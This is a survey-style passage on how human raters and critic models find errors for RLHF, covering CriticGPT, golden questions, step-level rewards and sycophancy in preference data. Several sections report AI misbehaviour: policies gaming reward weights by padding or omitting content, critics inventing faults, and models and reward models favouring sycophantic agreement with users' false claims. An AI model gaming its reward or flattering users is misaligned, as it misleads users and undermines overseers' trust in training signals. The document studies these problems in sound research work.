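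More time helps even experts. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that error marks made by a person or a program improve after a second pass, including when experts do both the marking and the review. Clearer instructions may also help. When Zouhar and colleagues rewrote the guidelines and added a tutorial, while still showing one translation at a time, the gap between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. That drop is nearly as large as the one from showing two more translations on the screen, though this trial covered only four sets of translations.

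The question itself has two effects that these other factors don't explain as easily. Asking for errors gives the developer something to check and correct, such as a highlighted date, while a preference can't be traced to a cause. It also seems to tie raters' overall scores more closely to the errors they have just looked for. Neither effect helps with an error that the rater never recognized. A developer whose raters don't know the subject would probably get more accurate labels by paying for experts, or for ten minutes with a reference work, than by rewording the question. If the raters are already experts, the choice depends more on budget. Song and colleagues estimate that the price of two error-marked translations buys three preference judgments, which rank systems about as well but don't record what was wrong.

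## Tools that help raters find faults

Developers can help raters find faults by giving them a critic, a language model that comments on what may be wrong with another model's answer. For the polished Suez answer, a good critic would write that the canal opened in 1869, and the rater would only have to check that date. Critics are useful if checking a reported error is easier than finding one. Developers can also plant errors in answers, both to train critics and to test whether raters are paying attention.

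### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested an early critic at OpenAI on summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters first wrote summaries, and the team trained a model to imitate them. Raters then critiqued the model's summaries, and the team trained a new model to write both summaries and critiques. Finally, raters judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict those judgments.

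In the main experiment, raters listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could adopt any of them with a click. The assisted raters reported about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. They found faults in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters working alone. On average, they scored the model's summaries 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for raters working alone.

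The extra reports could have been mistakes that raters copied from the critic. To check, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and later had the same writers judge the raters' reports.

| Result for the deliberately flawed summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
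| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critic helped raters find more faults, though they still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. Raters reported more faults in total and the share of valid reports hardly changed, so the number of invalid reports also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Across all the summaries, most of the additional faults were minor, and more of them concerned missing content than inaccuracies.

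Some of the critic's comments were trivial. The team made it critique even perfect summaries. In one published sample, all five of its distinct comments were about the word "principals", which should have been "principles". Raters marked three of the five as helpful.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

A critic trained to imitate raters may learn to miss the same errors they do. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, instead used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Contractors had to judge critiques, which is difficult without knowing what is wrong with the code, so the team had the contractors insert the bugs themselves.

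To train a model to critique code, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if reviewing someone else's work. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then compared three model-written critiques with their own description, rating whether each critique caught the bug, missed other serious problems, raised trivial points or invented faults, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and PPO trained the critic to score well on it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, possibly because contractors disagreed more about critiques when they had no known bug to judge them by.

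The team compared the critics with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors rated CriticGPT's critique above a human one 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique marked down 6% of "flawless" answers this severely. Some of the difference may arise because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. CriticGPT may also have persuaded some raters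 of faults that it invented.

### Invented and trivial faults

Critics invent faults and raise trivial ones much more often than people do. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but still more than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims caught more real bugs and also contained more spurious ones. They could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

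$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages highlighted}$$

A larger λ favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. Raising λ is similar to lowering a rater's criterion. The team did not know which value of λ would produce the best training data.

People can filter out some of the false alarms. In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and added new ones less often. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented and trivial faults than CriticGPT's, but more than contractors working alone produced.

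Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain an error. A critic correctly reports 15 of these errors but also wrongly reports an error in 24 of the 80 sound answers. A rater who accepts every report marks 39 answers as faulty, and 38% of them are. If the rater instead looks up each claim and rejects 18 of the false reports and one of the correct ones, 70% of the 20 marked answers are faulty. Checking the claims removes most of the labels that would have penalized a sound answer and could have taught a policy to avoid making claims, although the rater finds no errors that the critic missed.

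McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on labels from assisted raters, because it would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases. If one critic suggests the same mistake to every rater, the errors do not cancel out over many labels, as different raters' random mistakes partly do.

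### Critics and the choice between two answers

Critics have helped raters less with preference questions. Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help raters choose the better of two summaries. They treated the consensus of five unassisted raters as the correct choice. Critiques written by people significantly improved a single rater's accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be due to chance.

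McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem without running the code. Only one of the solutions passed the problem's tests. Critiques from an early version of their critic made no significant difference, because it couldn't find the bugs in these solutions. Human critiques did help with summaries, so the lack of benefit here probably came from the critics rather than from the preference question. A critic that could find the wrong date should help a rater choose between the Suez answers, if the rater cares about the date.

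### Attention or trust

In the summary experiment, raters assisted by a critic reported about 50% more faults in total than unassisted raters, but the results don't suggest that the critic made them more attentive to faults it hadn't mentioned. They adopted about as many faults from the critic as unassisted raters found, and wrote only about half as many reports of their own. They may have searched less, or they may have clicked on a critique to avoid typing a fault they had already noticed. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

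Cases where the model is wrong give a clearer test. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had people answer the difficult questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. Some people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, which raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People mostly gained by adopting correct suggestions, not by catching the model's mistakes. But many of the questions required specialist knowledge, so people may have doubted the model's answer without knowing the right one.

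The information a tool shows raters also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an assistant at Google DeepMind that checks facts in sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the majority verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed. Raters then judged the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

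| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raters alone, by majority verdict | 80.6% |
| Assistant alone | 87.7% |
| Assistant, with unaided raters taking the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| Assistant, with raters taking those sentences and seeing its evidence | 91.3% |

On the uncertain sentences, the assistant was less accurate than unaided raters (60.5% versus 71.3%), but the last row of the table implies that seeing the evidence raised the raters' accuracy to about 85%.

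These raters saw only search results and quotations. When Jain and colleagues also showed the assistant's explanation, confidence and verdict, raters relied on the assistant too much. Evidence alone helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A rater who reads "opened in November 1869" in an encyclopedia entry can judge the Suez date directly, while one who reads only the verdict "inaccurate" has to decide whether to trust the assistant. Quotations therefore provide missing knowledge that raters can use without deferring to the assistant, although it still chooses which quotations to show.

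The benefit disappeared as raters improved with practice. Even evidence alone stopped helping, and showing raters the assistant's conclusions made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether assisted raters still outperform unassisted ones.

Prompting people to think harder isn't a dependable remedy either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people reviewing plans and drafts written by AI. After statistical adjustment, people who received "what if" prompts were the most accurate at judging whether the work contained errors. But people prompted about the plan's assumptions were less accurate than those who received no prompt. People were more accurate on tasks that contained errors than on error-free ones, where the typical mistake is doubting correct work.

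### Questions with known answers

Developers can also check raters by mixing in questions whose answers they know, often called golden questions. A developer might plant a wrong date in a correct answer and see whether the rater reports it. Planted errors alone measure only hits and misses, so a rater who marks everything as false would get a perfect score. To estimate sensitivity and criterion separately, the developer also needs answers known to be correct. Planting many errors also makes errors more common, which may make raters more willing to report them, as probe trials did in visual search.

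Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend checking raters with questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They tested this with 90 people recruited online, who each chose the safer of two responses in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The checks looked like ordinary questions for half the participants, while for the other half the same two questions included an instruction such as "please select Response 1".

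| Type of check | Accuracy on other questions, passed both checks | Accuracy on other questions, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Tells the rater what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised checks separated careful from careless raters slightly better, by 11 points instead of 7. But each person answered only seven other questions, so the 4-point advantage is less than a third of one question, which is weak evidence with 45 people in each group. There were also only two checks, and someone choosing at random would pass both a quarter of the time.

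More checks help, but less than one might expect, because raters can respond to them. Suppose a careful rater is almost certain to earn the bonus. That rater can relax a little and still probably earn it. Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer sets the pay and the pass mark so that raters still choose the intended level of effort, the variance in who passes falls roughly in proportion to

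$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

where *n* is the number of checks. If effort were fixed, the variance would fall exponentially. Under this formula, going from 10 checks to 100 reduces it by a factor of only about 4.5.

How the checks are chosen also limits what they can measure. The team selected questions for which a reward model predicted the answer with near certainty, and suggests having experts review them. This avoids penalizing raters for reasonable disagreement, but it favors easy questions, so a rater could pass every check and still miss a wrong date that looks plausible.

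### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors are useful for measuring raters only if they are about as hard to find as the errors models make. In McAleese and colleagues' study, planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than natural ones. But contractors had designed the planted bugs to be difficult, and the natural ones were bugs that a rater had already caught. The comparison left out natural bugs that nobody had noticed, which are the ones developers most need to know about.

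Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, found the opposite pattern with reward models. In their factuality test, a reward model has to pick the one accurate answer out of four. Some of the false answers came from language models responding normally, and others from models told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models did worst when all the false answers came from models responding normally, and the team suggests that reward models are good at detecting errors that a model was told to make.

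The natural errors may not have been as hard as this implies. Two language models judged which answers were accurate, and the team kept only the cases where both models agreed. If both wrongly judged an accurate answer to be false, a reward model would be marked wrong for choosing it. Such labeling mistakes are more likely for natural answers, because the model that wrote them had not been told to include an error. The test also involved no human raters, who might find different errors difficult.

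Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about using models to plant errors. Simply instructing a model to make factual errors doesn't seem to produce more natural errors than people do, which is what McAleese and colleagues hoped to get from models trained to insert bugs.

Unrealistic errors can still be useful for training. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite good answers to include errors, then trained the same models to avoid the rewritten versions. One seven-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 60% on a multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA*, compared with 51% when trained on ordinary rejected answers. For a model twice that size, the two methods differed by half a percentage point.

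Planting unrealistic errors can give a badly misleading estimate of how many errors raters miss. Suppose a developer plants 20 errors and raters find 16, or 80%. They also find 40 natural errors. If natural errors are equally easy to find, there were 50 in total and the raters missed 10. But if raters find only 40% of natural errors, there were 100 and they missed 60. To find out which is true, the developer would need experts to spend much longer than the raters did on a random sample of unaltered answers. The developer could then reuse the errors the experts found to check raters.

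## How marked faults become a training signal

A rater who marks "1859" in the polished Suez answer identifies the exact word that is wrong, but an ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single score. To use the mark more directly, developers can give each passage its own reward, train the policy on the marked or corrected text, or have a model rewrite the marked passage and use the two versions as a preference pair.

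### Locating the cause of a low score

Suppose the policy writes a 100-word answer with one wrong date and gets a low reward at the end. The reward doesn't identify which words to make less likely, which is called the credit assignment problem. PPO handles this with a value model, which estimates from an unfinished answer what reward the finished one will get. If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the policy writes "1859", the policy becomes less likely to write that date. But the value model needs the final scores of many answers to learn which words lower the reward, whereas a rater's mark gives the location directly.

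In an experiment on toxic text, Wu and colleagues tested how much knowing the location of a fault helps training. They used an automatic toxicity detector instead of raters. One copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, received a single reward at the end of each text, equal to one minus the text's toxicity. Another copy received a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity of the text so far. If that toxicity goes from 0.1 to 0.1 to 0.6, the second sentence gets a reward of 0 and the third gets −0.5. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the single reward, so the main difference between the copies was when the reward arrived.

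Each copy wrote four texts per prompt. The toxicity score of the most toxic of the four averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. The team tuned the two versions separately, and the one with sentence rewards ended up with a drift penalty only a third as strong. A weaker penalty tends to lower toxicity, but it also tends to make text less fluent. The version with sentence rewards was more fluent, so the weaker penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

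A reward model can learn something about where an error is without raters marking it. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models on ordinary preferences, but added a penalty whenever the score partway through an answer differed from the final score. One of these models then scored a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as the later numbers proved correct.

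Step labels still seem to help. On ProcessBench, which tests how well models find errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov's best model trained only on final answers scored 44.9 out of 100, and a model trained on step labels scored 78.3. But the model trained on step labels was also larger, with 72 billion parameters compared to eight billion, so the labels may account for only part of the gap.

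### A reward for each passage

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a small Google model, to answer questions using passages from Wikipedia. Raters marked faults in its answers to 2,853 training questions. They could see the passages and a human-written answer, so they could check facts without knowing the subject. Two raters agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

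The team trained three reward models on these reports. One judges each sub-sentence, meaning the text between commas or semicolons, for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. Another judges each sentence for incorrect or unverifiable facts. Both return +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The third scores the whole answer for completeness, and the team trained it on comparisons, because earlier work had found these more reliable for judging a whole text. Leaving out the drift penalty, the total reward is

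$$R = 0.3 \sum_{\text{sub-sentences}} r_{\text{relevance}} + 0.5 \sum_{\text{sentences}} r_{\text{facts}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{completeness}}$$

The policy receives each part of the reward when it finishes the passage that part covers. The polished Suez answer is one sentence with two sub-sentences. If both are relevant, it earns 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1 before the completeness reward is added. The plain answer earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The abstention also earns 0.8 if the reward models detect no fault in it, so only the completeness reward can separate it from the plain answer.

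Raters then judged answers to 200 test questions. The policy trained on marked faults made fewer factual errors than one trained on preferences, and its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. Preference training also reduced factual errors, though by less, and made answers more irrelevant or repetitive than before. Raters favored the fault-trained policy's overall quality in 61 cases (30.5%) and the preference-trained policy's in 49 (24.5%), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

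The preference-trained policy was a weak baseline. Its reward model predicted raters' choices correctly only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The factual reward model was right about 77.8% of sentences, but never reporting an error would have been right about roughly 68%, if errors were as common in the test sentences as in the training ones. The preferences may have been hard to learn because raters compared long answers that all came from the same small model. A developer with clearer preference data might see a smaller benefit from marked faults.

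### Choosing the weights

With separate rewards, the developer must decide how much each kind of fault matters. Suppose the policy can add an accurate sentence that contains two irrelevant sub-sentences. Using the weights above, the sentence's reward is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so adding it lowers the total reward. If the developer lowers the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.2, the sentence's reward becomes +0.1, and the policy can raise its total reward by padding its answer.

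Wu and colleagues saw this when they changed only the relevance weight. The table shows the shares of text that their reward models classified as error-free.

| Relevance weight | Answer length compared with weight 0.3 | Sentences judged factual | Sub-sentences judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% shorter | 76.0% | 63.7% |
| 0.3 | Same | 81.6% | 51.3% |
| 0.2 | 11% longer | 86.0% | 42.5% |

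The policy with the lowest relevance weight made the fewest false claims because it drew more heavily on the source passages, even when the question didn't call for that material. When the team removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large parts of the passages. When the team removed the factual reward instead, the policy answered without using the passages and often made up facts.

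Counting faults can also penalize a good answer that differs from the expected one. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) argue this for grammar correction in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*. The usual measures compare a system's edits with those in a reference correction, and a system that rewrites the whole sentence fluently may match few of them. In comparisons between a free rewrite and a more conventional correction, one widely used edit-counting measure matched human judgments only 39.8% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the scoring model that Ryu and colleagues built.

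Despite the title, their model also learns from marked errors. Its training penalty combines three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{overall preference}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{criteria}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{spans}}$$

The criteria are grammar, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning. The last part trains the model to predict whether a correction resolves each marked error. When scoring, the model uses only the overall judgment, so the marks can guide what it learns without attaching a set penalty to each error. Results barely changed when the team varied the two weights, even down to zero, which suggests that the marks added little here. But the labels came from three language models rather than people, and the team didn't use these scores to train a policy to correct grammar.

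### Marking the first wrong step

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison between judging a whole answer and locating its fault. A developer can label a solution by its final answer (outcome supervision) or label its individual steps (process supervision).

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared process-based and outcome-based feedback on school arithmetic problems. Raters saw a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution. If they marked the third of five steps, the step reward model learned that the solution was correct through step two and incorrect from step three on. The outcome reward model got the same label for all five steps, based on whether the final answer was right.

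To train the policy with step rewards, the team had it write 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and repeated this until the solution was finished. The policy then learned to imitate the finished solutions. For outcome rewards, the policy wrote 96 whole solutions and learned from the best one. The table compares both methods with a policy that never learned from human-written solutions and was rewarded only for correct final answers.

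| How the policy learned | Wrong final answers | Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer checks only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions, then outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Checking only final answers missed bad reasoning. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The policy correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

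Once the policy had learned from human-written solutions, step labels had no measurable advantage over outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model had in effect learned to check steps. Its judgments matched the raters' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. This may be because recognizing a wrong step is easier than working out the answer. The step reward model also benefited from outcome labels, because the team started with the outcome model and trained it further on only 1,560 rated solutions.

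The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy. The 19.8% is an average over raters, but the figure falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters report it and rises to 31.7% if one report is enough.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with harder problems and about 800,000 step labels. Their step reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A long sound solution can therefore score below a short one, since five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90 but 20 give 0.67. The model chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem and picked a correct one for 78% of problems, more than the outcome reward model did.

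The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the team ran a fairer test with smaller models. They used the large step reward model to label the same solutions in two ways, either step by step or as a whole. Small reward models trained on the step labels did better at every amount of data. Since both kinds of label came from the same model and covered the same solutions, this is strong evidence that marking where the errors are in itself helps a reward model. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier study found no such benefit because it had too few step labels. They did not train a policy with any of these reward models, so their results show only that step labels help in choosing among finished solutions.

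The researchers mostly showed raters solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current reward model scored highly. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way achieved the same results with 2.6 times less data. It also made errors common, so raters had little reason to expect a sound solution. Developers can do this in mathematics because a program can check the final answer, but there is usually no such check for an essay or a medical explanation.

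### Replacing human step labels

Human step labels are expensive. *ScalePRM* (2025) points out that the 800,000 labels covered only 12,000 problems, and proposes having a model check every step several times and combining its verdicts. Another approach estimates a step's quality from what happens when the model continues from it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) uses labels made this way to train a model that writes software tests. The team reviewed 450 of these labels by hand and corrected 46, about 10%.

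Some kinds of steps can be labeled more reliably than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to search for information and answer questions. Its labeling model and a more advanced model agreed almost perfectly on steps that gave an answer (kappa 0.82) but hardly at all on reasoning steps (0.12). Labeling a reasoning step meant judging whether a passage provided "new useful information", which is much less clear-cut than whether an answer is right.

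A policy can learn to exploit a step reward model, just as it can one that scores whole answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore replaces learned judgments of steps with checks that a program can run. This avoids rater error where such checks exist, but no program can check whether a sentence about the Suez Canal is misleading.

### Marking an error or correcting it

Raters could also correct the errors they find. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, compared marking errors with correcting them in English-to-German translations of TED talks. Ten people, mostly translation students, each marked the wrong words in 100 sentences and corrected another 100. Correcting took about five times as long as marking.

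For corrected sentences, the model learns to reproduce the rater's version. For marked ones, it learns from its own translation, with a weight on each word. Training maximizes

$$\sum_t \delta_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the word at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and the weight $\delta_t$ is +0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for a marked one. In "The Suez Canal opened in 1859", training would make the first five words more likely and "1859" less likely.

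A mark shows that a word is wrong but doesn't supply the right one. Suppose the correct year is 1869, and the model gives it a probability of 30%, gives 1859 a probability of 40%, and gives other wrong years 30% in total. If training halves the probability of 1859 and the rest rise in proportion, 1869 reaches 40% and the other wrong years together reach 40%. The model gives the right year more often, but it is still wrong 60% of the time. Training on a correction would raise the probability of 1869 directly.

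In the translation study, this disadvantage made little difference. Training on about 1,000 sentences raised the model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 23.9 to 24.6, whether the sentences were marked or corrected. A model trained on a fifth of the corrections, which took about as long to collect as all the marks, reached only 24.1. Human judges saw a slightly larger difference between the two methods, preferring the new translation to the original model's in 49% of cases after training on corrections and in 43% after training on marks.

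The position of the marks made only a small difference. Kreutzer and colleagues also replaced the marks in each sentence with a single score based on how many words the rater had marked, and BLEU was still 24.5. Randomly placed marks gave 24.1. A score for one sentence already narrows an error down to a few words, but a single score for a long answer or a 20-step proof leaves many more places where the error could be.

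Raters also used different standards for the two tasks. They left 26% of sentences unmarked when marking errors, but only 0.3% unchanged when making corrections, often rewording translations that were already acceptable. They agreed with each other less about marks than about corrections (0.20 against 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Raters could still miss errors when correcting a sentence. For example, the model had changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the corrected translation kept the mistake.

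### Rewriting marked passages into preference pairs

A model can do the rewriting instead. In the method that CH-Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, raters marked passages they liked or disliked in answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and ticked reasons from a list. The answers drew on restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. The raters annotated 277 answers, marking 4.7 dislikes and 0.5 likes per answer. They took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 when they only chose the better one.

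Llama then revised its own answer using the source document, the marks and the reasons, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. If a rater had marked "1859" as false and the phrase about Africa as unnecessary, the first revision would change the date to 1869 and the second would remove the phrase. This gives two preference pairs, each with the later version preferred. The 277 answers produced 1,303 such pairs.

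The team trained Llama on several versions of this data. Four people made 263 comparisons of the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the team converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training data | Preference pairs | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 0 | 1383 |
| Final rewrites, by imitation only | 0 | 1377 |
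| Choices between two original answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first revision | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| A sample of the single revisions | 277 | 1620 |
| All the single revisions | 1,303 | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the gap between 1634 and 1465 means judges would prefer the model trained on all the revisions about 73% of the time, though with so few comparisons anything from 51% to 81% is plausible. A language model judge found a larger gap, 1629 against 1376, in 2,898 comparisons. The extra pairs account for little of the gain, since a sample of 277 revisions did almost as well as all 1,303.

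If both of Llama's answers give the wrong date, 1859, a rewrite can still introduce the right one, but choosing between the answers cannot. The experiment therefore changed more than the question put to raters. The models trained on revisions had also first learned to imitate the final rewrites, and most of them used a different training formula from the model trained on choices. Raters reportedly chose between answers only after marking both, so their preferences may already have reflected the faults they had found. The team did not test having Llama rewrite its answers without human marks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the raters and how much from letting the model revise its work.

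People liked the answers more, but nobody counted the false statements in them. Only three of the 19 listed reasons for disliking a passage concerned wrong facts or misused sources. Others included wordiness, poor tone and disagreement. A model trained on these marks could therefore get much higher ratings without becoming more truthful.

Raters agreed moderately on which of two answers was better (kappa 0.47), but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark and why. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that raters who mark different passages don't necessarily disagree, since each might accept the others' marks as reasonable. That is plausible, but they didn't check it with the raters.

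Pairs that differ by only a few words can also disrupt training. Direct preference optimization rewards the policy for making the preferred text more likely, relative to the rejected text, than it was at the start. If the probability of the correct date, 1869, falls from 30% to 20% while that of the wrong date, 1859, falls from 40% to 10%, training counts this as progress even though the correct date has become less likely. When the team used this method on the single revisions, training sometimes broke down completely. They got their best results with a variant designed for nearly identical pairs.

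### What an unmarked passage means

Raters miss some errors, and training methods treat those missed errors differently. Suppose 20 of 100 sentences are false, and raters mark eight of them and no true ones. That leaves 12 false sentences among the 92 unmarked. A developer who labels every unmarked sentence "no error", as Wu and colleagues did for most sentences, trains the reward model to treat these 12 as correct. The word weights used by Kreutzer and colleagues directly train the policy to repeat unmarked errors.

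Unmarked passages cause less trouble with rewriting, because they usually appear in both versions and so favor neither. Lightman and colleagues avoided part of the problem by leaving the steps after the first wrong one unlabeled. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained Alibaba's coding models on user feedback by labeling passages positive, neutral or negative and using a method that needs no pairs. A neutral label lets a developer exclude a passage when the user's reaction gives no evidence about it. Coding performance improved by 13.3 percentage points on one internal test, but that figure covers all the team's work with user feedback, so it doesn't show how much the passage labels contributed.

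Omissions are harder to handle because there is no text to mark. The translators working for Kreutzer and colleagues couldn't mark a missing word and asked for a way to do so. Wu and colleagues needed a separate reward for completeness. When they removed it, the answers stayed concise and mostly factual but left out relevant information. If a developer penalizes only marked passages, a policy can escape the penalty for "1859" either by correcting the date or by leaving it out.

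## What training on preferences does to truthfulness

Training on preferences could make a model better at sounding right without making it right more often. According to this argument, raters miss errors and favor confident, long or agreeable answers, reward models learn these preferences, and policies then learn to exploit them. Each step has some experimental support, but the effects are often small and depend heavily on whether anyone could check the answers.

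### What raters reward

Crowdworkers overlook most factual errors in confident prose even when looking for them, and explaining a choice doesn't seem to make people check it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. In a fifth of trials, the justification page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. Participants noticed 9% of these swaps. One praised the "specific and accurate information" in a rejected answer that called Lucifer a planet. Ordinary rating involves no swaps, so this result doesn't estimate how many errors raters catch, but it suggests that a rater's written reasons are weak evidence of care.

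Raters may also reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. If a user writes "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1859", a sycophantic answer confirms the wrong date. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature changed the chance that a rater would choose an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

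Agreeing with a user is only a fault if the user is wrong, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated sound claims from unsound ones in three datasets. A language model graded how much each answer validated the user's claim. The table shows how often people chose the more validating answer and how often they chose the less validating one.

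| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers | Visitors to a public website | Raters in five countries |
| Chosen answer more validating | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chosen answer less validating | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

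When one answer was more validating than the other, people chose it 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In HH-RLHF, much of this preference was for answers that validated claims deserving agreement. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its users strongly favored answers that endorsed invalid moral claims.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the mistaken belief in it. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, since its users judge answers to their own prompts. But the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF also wrote their own messages, and they only slightly preferred answers that validated invalid moral claims. People may mind correction less when they have made up a question for pay.

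### What reward models learn

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, using 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Part of the 95% is therefore due to the persuasive answer's explanation rather than its agreement with the user. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

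These figures are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. The team sampled 4,096 agreeing answers to each prompt and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, so the raters saw unusually persuasive falsehoods.

In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, users suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

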